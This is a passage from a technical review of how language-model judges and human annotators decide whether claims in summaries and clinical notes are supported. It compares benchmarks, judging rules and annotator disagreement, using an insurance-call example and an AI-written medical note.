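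Claim C would probably be sorted as unverifiable, so no step would check whether the customer was frustrated. Under the sorting prompt, a claim about the source's subject is inferential if the source neither directly supports nor directly refutes it. Claim B would therefore be inferential, but so would claim E, that the customer switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus.

The paper's example shows the same problem with the claim that SriLankan Airlines has an all-Airbus fleet apart from its discontinued air taxis. The source mentions the end of the air taxis but contains no information about which aircraft are in the fleet. HalluTree classifies the claim as inferential and correctly rejects it, but the claim is unsupported because the source is missing a fact that no reasoning from it could supply.

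To check an inferential claim, the language model lists facts from the source and may add background facts that are certain or common knowledge. It decides whether these facts support the claim, then writes a numbered argument and checks each step. For claim B, the background facts would have to include the warrant about why customers switch, which the model might or might not accept as common knowledge. The prompt also includes instructions not to be pedantic and to reject mainly contradictions and unfounded claims. A judge following these instructions could plausibly accept claim B and reject claim E, two claims that entailment labels cannot distinguish.

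However, the same language model both proposes the warrant and judges whether it is good enough. If the model shares a mistaken assumption with the summary's writer, a human reader can see the mistake in the written argument, but the model may still accept it.

Oomen and colleagues tested what happened when they sent every claim through the same check. This table gives the balanced accuracy on four of their five datasets, in percent, with the share of claims that HalluTree classified as inferential in the first row:

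| | Interviews | Meetings | CNN news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential claims | 14.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 58.0 |
| HalluTree | 66.4 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 83.7 |
| All claims treated as extractive | 57.8 | 68.6 | 58.4 | 80.1 |
| All claims treated as inferential | 65.8 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 83.0 |
| One small classifier alone (MiniCheck) | 73.6 | 77.6 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Treating every claim as extractive lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on the Wikipedia data, which has the most inferential claims, compared with 8.6 to 11.2 points on the other three datasets. The paper concludes that sorting helps because the reasoning step improves results on claims that need inference, but if so, the Wikipedia data should have shown the largest drop. The inferential check may be useful mainly for catching inventions that the two classifiers let through.

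On the two conversation datasets, HalluTree scored only 0.6 points higher when it sorted claims than when it treated every claim as inferential. On interviews, MiniCheck, one of HalluTree's two small classifiers, beat the whole system by 7.2 points when used alone. HalluTree needs separate model calls for each stage, and a sorting mistake can send a claim to the wrong check.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

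Si and colleagues trained a much smaller judge, FaithLens, to explain each verdict. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write explanations for existing examples, and discarded any example where the larger model's verdict did not match the original label. They also discarded explanations that did not make the model they were training more confident in the correct label. These two filters, and a third that kept the data varied, cut the training set from about 52,000 examples to 28,000.

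In a second stage of training, FaithLens received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, to the correct verdict. The second reward encourages clear explanations, but it doesn't test whether their warrants are sound. If claim B is labeled "supported", the explanation "The customer wanted to keep Dr. Lee" would probably lead Llama to the correct verdict, although it only repeats the claim.

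People compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, with the rest tied. However, an explanation that readers find informative can still rest on a doubtful assumption.

Across 12 datasets, FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2 and 82.1% for o3. It cost about $0.10 to run on 1,200 examples, while GPT-5.2 cost $15.30. On HoVer, a dataset of claims that require combining several facts, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.9%. Combining stated facts is a form of inference, but it doesn't require assumptions about what people usually want or feel.

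### Errors in individual reasoning steps

CLATTER, HalluTree and FaithLens report results by dataset, not separately for inferential claims. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It tests whether judges can find unfaithful steps in the reasoning that language models write while answering questions about a text. A step is faithful if the text directly supports everything the step asserts or if the step follows by valid deduction. Like the strict definition of faithfulness, this criterion rules out defeasible inferences such as claim B.

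The benchmark has two parts. The grounding part uses questions about Wikipedia passages, where most errors involve mishandled facts. The inference part uses passages from standardised exams, where most errors are faulty reasoning. The two most common errors in the inference part, at 34.4% each, are misreading what an argument claims and making an *overreaching claim*, a conclusion stronger than the evidence supports. Stating claim B as certain when the call only makes it likely would be an overreaching claim.

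These are some of the judges' F1 scores for telling faithful steps from unfaithful ones, in percent, averaged over the two datasets in each part:

| Judge | Grounding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

Among the stronger judges, Gemini did better on inference than on grounding, while GPT-5.4 did worse. The small models did much worse on inference, but part of that difference may come from the measure. About 47% of the grounding steps were unfaithful, compared with about 30% of the inference steps. If the F1 scores are for unfaithful steps, a judge that flagged every step would score about 63% on grounding and 46% on inference.

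Telling judges what errors to look for helped, as it had for ChatGPT in 2024. When Pham and colleagues gave the judges a list of error types with definitions, Gemma-4-31B's F1 rose by 7.4 points on grounding and 10.1 on inference, compared with a prompt to judge only whether each step was faithful. Qwen3.5-27B's F1 rose by 2.6 and 9.2 points. Both models gained more on reasoning errors than on factual ones.

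The benchmark provides little evidence about claims like D, that the customer would not have switched without cover for Dr. Lee. Many of the exam questions involve hypothetical scenarios, such as which new fact would weaken an argument. Pham and colleagues considered faithfulness to the context ill-defined for these questions, so they kept only questions answerable from the passage alone. This removed 65% of one exam dataset and 52% of the other.

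Pham and colleagues' test set is also poorly suited to finding assumptions that judges share. Three models from two families, Gemma and Qwen, first labelled every step, and in 79.2% of cases they agreed on whether the step was faithful. Pham and colleagues built the training set from reasoning on which the models largely agreed, and had people label a test set of reasoning on which the models disagreed. If all three models accepted the same unsupported assumption, that mistake could enter the training data as a correct label, and the test set would probably leave it out.

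The final answer was still correct in 49.5% of the test examples with at least one unfaithful step. The same could happen when a judge writes out its reasoning about a claim. A correct verdict on claim B would not show that the judge used a sound warrant, so anyone relying on the explanation has to check it separately.

### Newer judges on conversations

In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that language-model judges, including GPT-4, did poorly on dialogue summaries and that specialised metrics could outperform them. Newer models have changed that. Si and colleagues report these macro-F1 scores for a cleaned version of Tang and colleagues' data, in percent:

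| Checker | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| o3 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 83.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 79.8 |
| FaithLens | 85.1 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on interviews but was well behind DeepSeek on meetings, so a good result on one kind of conversation may not carry over to another. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original's examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The cleaning may also have made the test easier. If many of the ambiguous examples were inferences on which readers could reasonably disagree, these scores are little evidence of how judges would handle such inferences.

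In *Dial-SummEr* (2026), a more recent dataset, people labeled errors in dialogue summaries at two levels: mistakes about speakers and turns, and mistakes about what someone said within a turn. These errors were hard for language-model judges to detect. Most of the dataset's unsupported additions came at the end of a summary. Summaries often end with an outcome or an overall impression, so some of these additions may be inferences about what the conversation meant.

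## How much inference the written rule allows

Language-model judges and human annotators both follow a written rule about what counts as support, and changing a few words of that rule can reverse their verdict on an inferred claim.

### Four rules applied to the insurance call

The strictest of four recently used rules comes from *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study of clinical notes by Augnito, which makes software for writing them. The study's first judge had to decide whether the conversation "explicitly supported" each claim and mark anything "not directly stated" as a hallucination.

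*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* evaluates FaithDial replies with a judge prompt that bans facts found in neither the knowledge passage nor the earlier dialogue. The prompt allows paraphrase and small talk but has no instruction about inference.

When Si and colleagues compared general language models with FaithLens, they gave the general models a looser rule, adapted from earlier work. Under this rule, a statement should be "strongly implied" by the document but does not need explicit support.

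In the fourth rule, Ramprasad and colleagues told their human fact-checkers to mark new information in a dialogue summary if it was "neither common knowledge nor a logical inference" and relied on external facts or deductions.

This table applies the four rules to the summary of the insurance call. The verdicts are one reading of the wording, and no judge or annotator produced them.

| Rule | A: Plus covers Dr. Lee from March | B: Switched to keep Dr. Lee | C: Was frustrated | D: Would not have switched without cover | E: Dr. Lee recommended Plus |
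|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No new facts | Pass | Probably fail | Unclear | Probably fail | Fail |
| Strongly implied | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Common knowledge and logical inference allowed | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fail |

Only the restatement and the invention get the same verdict under every rule. Claim C is unclear under the second rule because a judge must first decide whether frustration is a "fact". Claim D is unclear under the third rule because the customer's question implies that cover mattered, but not that only cover would have been enough.

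The last row depends on what "logical inference" means. If it covers only strict deductions, claims B, C and D all fail, but if it covers any sensible conclusion, B and C pass. The wording doesn't settle this, because it exempts logical inferences but treats "deductions" as a sign of error. The annotators marked "their son" as unsupported in the summary about Johnny and the kindergarten, so they would probably have rejected claim B too. The exemption for common knowledge was no clearer in practice. The study counts "Joe Biden" for "Biden" as an error, although most readers know his first name.

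FaithLens used a different rule, which requires the document to have "substantiated" all the information in a claim. Si and colleagues therefore compared FaithLens with models that had a looser instruction, though they scored all of them against the same labels. They did not test the effect of swapping the rules. They did test a prompt change that kept the same standard of support, asking for a written explanation before the verdict, and the average scores of GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5.2 changed by one point or less.

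### Augnito's two judges

Augnito varied the standard for judging faithfulness. A language model turned 100 anonymised doctor-patient transcripts into notes in the common SOAP format, which has sections for the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the assessment and the plan. One judge applied the "explicitly supported" rule. A second, inference-aware judge also accepted any "medically reasonable inference" that a trained clinician would draw.

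*Beyond Literal Summarization* sorts claims into five tiers, with the second split in two:

| Tier | In the transcript | In the note | Verdict of the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain, use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
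| 4. Speculated overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

The paper treats the line between tiers 3 and 4 as the critical one, but its tier 4 example doesn't do much to show where that line is. A family history of diabetes contradicts "no family history", so the example would fit equally well in tier 5. The difficult cases are claims that are consistent with the conversation but not sufficiently supported by it.

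The second judge follows five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from all four sections for the claim, a synonym or a paraphrase.
3. If there is a match, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If there is none, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a medical term for something the speakers said. If so, mark it as supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the reason.

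A claim must always fail if it includes a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts, a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest, or a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, or if it contradicts a stated fact.

The order of the steps can undermine that last condition. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a guideline from another company that sells note-writing software, gives the example of a patient who says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. A judge checking "The patient takes Prozac" could stop at step 3 before reaching the correction.

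On average, the strict judge flagged 35.2% of a note's claims as hallucinated, compared with 9.1% for the inference-aware judge and 10.4% for human annotators. Augnito concludes that the evaluation method, rather than real errors, produced most of the strict judge's flags.

The direction of that result is believable, but the size of the drop does not measure how many sound inferences the strict judge rejected, because that judge also rejected restatements, such as "emesis" for vomiting and "lisinopril" for Zestril, its brand name. The paper does not break the flags down by tier. Besides changing the rule, Augnito let the second judge look up medical terms, diagnoses and drug names in a reference collection and use evidence from any section of the note, so some of the improvement may come from these additions.

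Similar totals also don't mean that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. Suppose the judge flags 91 of the 1,000 claims in a set of notes and the annotators flag 104. They could disagree on as few as 13 claims, if the annotators flagged all 91 of the judge's, or as many as 195, if none of the flags overlap. The paper reports no claim-by-claim agreement, either between the judge and the annotators or among the annotators.

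### A diagnosis and a smoking history

*Beyond Literal Summarization* includes one transcript with its note. The patient has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, not always with food. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis.

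The note's assessment begins with "Peptic ulcer disease". Two warrants support this diagnosis. Such symptoms in a regular ibuprofen user often point to an ulcer, and a doctor who orders this test and this treatment probably suspects one. The strict judge rejected the diagnosis and the inference-aware judge accepted it. The real problem is that the note presents the disease as established before the test has been done, and neither verdict captures this. Inflammation of the stomach lining can cause similar pain. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would have had much better support, and the paper's example for tier 3 includes the word "likely".

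The note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. He said that he had smoked for about fifteen years and quit about ten years ago. A pack-year is a measure of how much someone has smoked:

pack-years = packs per day × years of smoking.

The figure of 15 pack-years is correct only if he smoked one pack a day for fifteen years, and the transcript never gives the daily amount. At half a pack a day the total would be 7.5, and at two packs a day it would be 30. The number matters because doctors use it to decide, among other things, whom to screen for lung cancer.

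This claim tests the line between tiers 3 and 4 better than a contradicted family history does. It looks like a medical term for "smoked for about fifteen years", so a judge could accept it at step 4, but a careful judge would notice that it contains a quantity the patient never gave. The note also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript. The doctor refers to a chart that might contain his age, but the chart is not part of the context.

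Two other entries show how statements without evidence can pass under a lenient rule. The inference-aware judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The judge also accepted a possible referral to a gastroenterologist as standard care, though the doctor had not mentioned one. In the printed note, the same sentence proposes an upper endoscopy, which would also pass as standard care, but the condition about unmentioned procedures would require the judge to reject it.

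According to the paper, both judges correctly rejected two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the printed note. They are also much cruder than the pack-year figure, so their rejection is weak evidence of how the second judge handles plausible inventions.

### Changing only the instruction

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the instruction. Claude Opus 5 searched 565 notes for possible errors, then reviewed 1,295 of those possible errors under two different instructions, with the evidence and settings unchanged. Three commercial products had written the notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, not note-writing software.

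The first instruction was to refute each alleged error if that was "at all defensible" or if in doubt. Valid grounds included paraphrase, normal documentation practice, clinical unimportance and "justified clinical inference". The second instruction was to uphold an alleged error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The first instruction, which Fox and colleagues call strict, is strict about alleged errors, so it lets more of the note's claims stand. Augnito's strict judge let fewer stand.

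| | Instruction to refute | Instruction to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged errors upheld | 121 (9.3%) | 1,023 (79.0%) |
| Notes with at least one upheld error | 27.8% | 96.5% |

All 902 changes were from refuted to upheld. Under the instruction to refute, switching the model to GPT-5.5 changed the share upheld by about 8 percentage points, to 17.8%, compared with about 70 points for changing the instruction.

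These figures do not isolate the effect of the inference clause, because the two instructions also differ on minor errors and on how to handle doubt. The clause also hardly applies to omissions, which made up about 31% of the alleged errors. Still, the experiment avoids the main confound in Augnito's study, because the reviewer had no new reference material under the second instruction.

A panel of models using the rule to refute reviewed all 5,898 alleged errors and upheld some kinds more often than others. It upheld 32.2% of those about doses and measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, but only 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities that a note recorded as done or definite. A reviewer can compare a dose with the transcript, but has to judge how firmly a note may state a possibility, such as whether it may say "peptic ulcer disease" without "suspected".

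Fox and colleagues also showed two clinicians 13 alleged errors that the panel had rated important but refuted. The clinicians considered all 13 genuine, which suggests that their standard was closer to the second instruction. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

### What independent studies of clinical notes count

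After the panel's review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The reviewers were told to excuse justified inferences, so many of the remaining additions are inventions. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations, though the consultations were by telephone. A rule that accepts standard summary phrases would be risky in such cases, because a routine examination finding is plausible for most patients whether or not anyone examined them.

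Other errors in the count depend on what the context includes. When a patient said that pain had started "yesterday", one product wrote "August 9, 2026". Anyone who knows the date of the visit can deduce that, but the transcript did not contain it. Fox and colleagues counted such dates as errors, though the panel rated very few of them important. Excluding invented dates and patient identities, which a patient record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

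The study separates inference from fabrication only in its instruction, and has no category for sound inferences. Surveys of clinicians who use these products separate them even less. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians check 356 AI-written drafts for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. There was no separate category for a diagnosis that appeared in the draft but was not stated during the visit.

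In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. One medical officer complained that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The evaluation discusses this remark under bias, along with a tendency to favour particular diagnoses, so the 47% may not reflect some of the worst inferences.

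The medical officer's complaint also points to a difficulty with the inference-aware rule. The rule's standard is what a trained clinician would infer, but the assessment section is supposed to record what this particular clinician concluded. A diagnosis can be reasonable given the symptoms and still misreport the doctor's opinion.

Notes written by people are not a reliable standard either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same researchers audited 98 reference notes by clinicians against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common problem, but some notes also recorded a doctor's guess as a firm diagnosis. One doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note listed the bruise as definite. Human reviewers can miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study in which unassisted clinicians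 found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Augnito's human figure of 10.4% may therefore be too low, and a judge that matches it may also be missing errors.

### What strict and lenient rules cost

A strict rule penalises reasoning that readers need. Augnito's sample note includes a plan for a "non-penicillin regimen" if the test for the bacterium is positive. The doctor never said this, but the patient is allergic to penicillin and, according to the paper, the standard treatment includes a related drug. The strict judge flagged this precaution. Augnito warns that training or prompting models to satisfy such a rule may produce notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. False alarms also take up reviewers' time and can make them less attentive to real errors.

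A lenient rule lets through the fabrications that are hardest to notice. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A reader will probably question that name but has little reason to question a smoking history of 15 pack-years. Once such a claim is in the record, later clinicians may treat it as something the patient said.

The balance between these costs determines how much certainty a rule should demand. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the cost of accepting a false claim and r the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pr. Accepting is cheaper when

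p > a / (a + r).

The right-hand side can be used to set the threshold τ. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, τ is 0.5, and if accepting a false claim is nine times as harmful, τ is 0.9. One summary may need several thresholds, because a wrong guess about a drug allergy, for example, can do far more harm than one about a family relationship.

Abridge rates support and severity separately, with five levels of support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about monitoring blood sugar and continuing metformin, a diabetes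 drug.

The middle level is useful for claims that Augnito's judge must either accept or label hallucinated. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would probably count as reasonable. The 15 pack-years would be questionable, because one pack a day is plausible but so are other amounts. Claim B could be either, depending on how likely it seems that the customer had another reason to switch. The severity rating would then be higher for a questionable smoking history than for a questionable remark about a patient's hobbies.

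Abridge reports that its checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. It does not report how many supported claims each checker wrongly flagged. The comparison therefore covers only one kind of error, and a checker that rejected every inference could also score well on it.

The choice of rule can also have legal consequences. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator treats software as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes clinical conversations. By that test, the unstated diagnosis in Augnito's sample note would matter even if it were correct.

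## When people disagree about the right label

Two careful people can follow the same written rule and still label a claim differently, and a checker's measured accuracy depends on whose label the researchers keep. Suppose 95% of readers would accept claim A (Plus covers Dr. Lee from March) as supported, but only 60% would accept claim C (the customer was frustrated). Researchers ask three readers about each claim and keep the majority's label. For claim C, the majority chooses "supported" with probability

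0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

A checker that always gave the more popular answer would still fail to match the label for claim C in 35% of such tests. If other researchers relabeled the claims with three new readers, their label for claim C would differ from the original 46% of the time (2 × 0.648 × 0.352). For claim A, the two labels would differ about 1% of the time.

### A guideline for interpretive claims

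Cresta, which sells contact-centre software, met this problem while building a judge for one of its products. The product answers clients' questions about their calls, such as why customers chose a plan, by writing a one-sentence claim about each call. For *FECT*, Cresta's researchers took 17 client questions and generated claims about 30 conversations for each, 510 in total. The public dataset uses synthetic conversations that imitate clients' calls, because the researchers could not publish the real ones.

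One of the claims, "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage," closely resembles claim B, that the customer switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee. In the conversation, the customer says, "Yes, there's a specific dentist we want to use," and then asks to make the change, but never says that the dentist is the reason.

When two annotators first labelled such claims as factual or non-factual without guidance, their kappa was only 0.28. "Factual" here means that the conversation supports the claim. Cresta then wrote a guideline called 3D, for "decompose, decouple, detach". Annotators split the claim into small parts, separate concrete words from interpretations, and check the relation between the parts on its own:

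| Step | What to check | In the dentist claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words with concrete meanings | "customer", "plan", "dentist coverage" | An explicit mention or reference |
| 2 | Words that describe them | "specific" | Explicit or implied |
| 3 | Feelings, attitudes and preferences | "chose" | Implied by the conversation |
| 4 | The relation between the parts | "for" | Explicit or implied |

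If any part fails, the whole claim is non-factual. The dentist claim passes all four steps, and claim B would probably pass for the same reasons. Claim E, that the customer switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus, would fail because nothing in the call mentions or implies a recommendation. The guideline can therefore separate a reasonable motive from an invented one, which a strict entailment rule cannot do.

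With the guideline, kappa rose to 0.58. Annotators now knew which part of a claim needed an inference, but they still had to decide for themselves how strongly the conversation must imply that part.

### The claims that Cresta removed

The annotators then discussed their disagreements. They had little trouble labeling a claim that a customer was satisfied to learn that a plan covered a certain doctor, because the customer had said, "That's great news!" Most disputes were about feelings that no remark clearly expressed, or about relations such as cause and effect.

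In one disputed case, annotators judged the claim that a customer was frustrated. The customer had said, "I'm concerned because I haven't received my VividCare Essentials Card yet," and was unsure how to get it. Some annotators saw only concern, while others assumed that the concern had led to frustration. They may have disagreed about the customer's mood or about what "frustrated" means, and the label does not record which.

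Another claim was that comprehensive coverage was the root cause of a customer's choice of plan. Some annotators accepted it because the customer had said, "I'm happy with the coverage of the new plan." Others thought a move, which the conversation also implied, was the more likely reason. People can be happy with a plan's coverage without having chosen the plan for it, so the second group had good reason to doubt the claim. But the annotators accepted the dentist claim, which also lacks a stated reason.

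Cresta removed 31 disputed claims about sentiment and 53 about relations. This left 410 claims, 345 factual and 65 non-factual, and kappa reached 0.82. The removal itself probably caused much of that last increase. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. They agree that 68 are factual and 12 are not, and they disagree on the other 20, with each calling 10 of those factual. Their kappa is 0.42. If someone deletes 16 of the 20 disputed claims and no labels change, kappa rises to 0.83.

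Removing the disputed claims also affects how reliable the claims appear. Of the 410 that remain, 15.9% are non-factual. If no claim was removed under both headings, the full set has 494 claims. The non-factual rate for that set would be 13.2% if every disputed claim counted as factual and 30.2% if none did.

Cresta leaves these claims out because a judge can't be right or wrong about a claim with no correct label. That makes sense for scoring, but these are the claims a client would most want help with.

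### Judge scores on the remaining claims

Cresta tested 17 models, most of them with four prompts, and ran each combination ten times. The basic prompts ask only whether the conversation supports the claim, and the other two contain the 3D guideline. Each kind comes in a version that asks for written reasoning before the verdict and a version that does not. These are some of the average F1 scores for detecting non-factual claims:

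| Model | Basic | Basic with reasoning | Guideline | Guideline with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

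Of the 410 claims, 65 were non-factual, so a judge that flagged every claim would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.159 and an F1 of 0.27. The best judge, o1, did far better, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.83. It caught about 54 of the 65 non-factual claims and wrongly flagged about seven others.

Cresta had adjusted the guideline prompt's structure and formatting for o1, which may explain part of o1's lead. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the guideline than without it, mainly because it raised more false alarms. GPT-4.1-nano scored much lower when it wrote out its reasoning, and its recall with the guideline fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Cresta suspects that the smallest models cannot handle the reasoning the task requires. But GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.53 to 0.61 when it reasoned under the basic prompt.

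o1's F1 of 0.86 comes from a set that excludes the disputed claims. If the 84 disputed claims were added back, half with each label, and o1 matched those labels no better than a coin toss, it would catch 75 non-factual claims in total, miss 32 and wrongly flag 28. Its F1 would then be 150/210, or 0.71. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on whose labels Cresta used.

The guideline prompt already favors accepting the label in such disputes, since it instructs the judge to accept a word like "annoyed" on "minimal implicit evidence" of negative feeling. In its example, a customer who discusses a slow delivery and then asks about filing a complaint must have been annoyed by the delivery. By that standard, claim C would probably pass, and the disputed claim about the missing card might too.

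Cresta sells the product that writes these claims, and its researchers wrote the guideline and ran the tests. A definition of support that accepts reasonable interpretations and a high score for its judge both suit the product, so labels from an outside group would be a useful check. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher on the 410 claims, but a better model would not settle the right label for the other 84.

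### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

Collecting more labels and averaging them can resolve a disagreement if there is a correct answer and each rater's mistakes are random. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption on 500 pairs of short texts from five entailment datasets. They asked 50 people per pair how likely the second text was to be true, given the first, on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unclear pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

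If raters differ only by random error, their ratings should form a single cluster around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with one bell curve and with a mixture that could have several, then checked which fit better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. More raters would only have made the split between raters clearer. The label for one disputed pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and the label for another on whether people who "confess that" something happened are telling the truth.

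The original labels were unstable too. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted their raters' answers to the datasets' categories, the new majority matched the original label for 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The conversion may have caused some of the mismatches.

In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences containing those words, and to 0.56 for a paragraph followed by a sentence. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the boating ruled out picnicking, and a smaller group stayed neutral. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the extra variance, and the researchers call this experiment exploratory.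 Still, the results give little reason to expect people to agree more about claim C after reading the transcript of an hour-long call.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions minimal because they wanted to know how people draw inferences without rules. Cresta's results suggest that a guideline would have removed some, but not all, of the disagreement.

People can accept one small addition to a text almost unanimously and mostly reject another. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined items that 100 people had labelled. When a claim added "said the report" to the text, 97 people accepted the addition. Only 32 accepted an added "American", and 7 accepted an added "all year round". The paper also describes items with more than one possible reading on which nearly everyone chose the same one, so high agreement doesn't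 prove that a claim has only one defensible label.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) explains that some annotators also accept a claim because its wording resembles the text. If a test set includes their labels, a checker that favours copied wording will look more accurate than it is.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that researchers should test models against the full range of human judgements. With a *graded label*, raters say how likely a claim is instead of answering yes or no, and researchers usually average their answers. A *distributional label* records the share of raters who chose each answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses distributional labels with the three usual entailment categories and treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than as error.

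Suppose raters judge how likely it is that a customer was frustrated, and their average rating is 50%. Every rater may be unsure, or half may be certain that the customer was frustrated and half certain of the opposite. A 50–50 split between "supported" and "unsupported" labels is ambiguous in the same way. Keeping each rater's graded answer avoids this ambiguity.

Scoring a checker against the distribution of raters' labels also allows partial credit. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that predict disagreement. For labels with no natural order, one of its measures adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of raters choosing each label. If 60% of raters accept claim C and a checker predicts 90%, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. A prediction of 55% has a distance of 0.1.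 Scored against the majority label, both predictions would count as correct.

The competition includes the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, a recent dialogue dataset that keeps every rater's answer. Between four and six outside observers rated each of about 7,000 replies for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi", which four observers rated 1, 3, 1 and 2. The people who wrote the replies also rated their own sarcasm, so researchers can compare what observers inferred with what the writers said they meant. Call transcripts rarely include the speaker's own account of what they meant. The corpus tests sarcasm and not faithfulness, but a reader deciding whether "It's no bother, I like talking to you people" is sincere faces the same question.

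The inferences in *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) are closer to claims like B and C. People rated 1,400 inferences from "0% true" to "100% true". The inferences were about 70 scenes from the television comedy *Friends*, chosen for their sarcasm and irony, and most are neither objectively true nor false. Each model argued for and against an inference and rated both arguments, and a formula turned those ratings into a probability. GPT-4o's probabilities had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at only 0.15.

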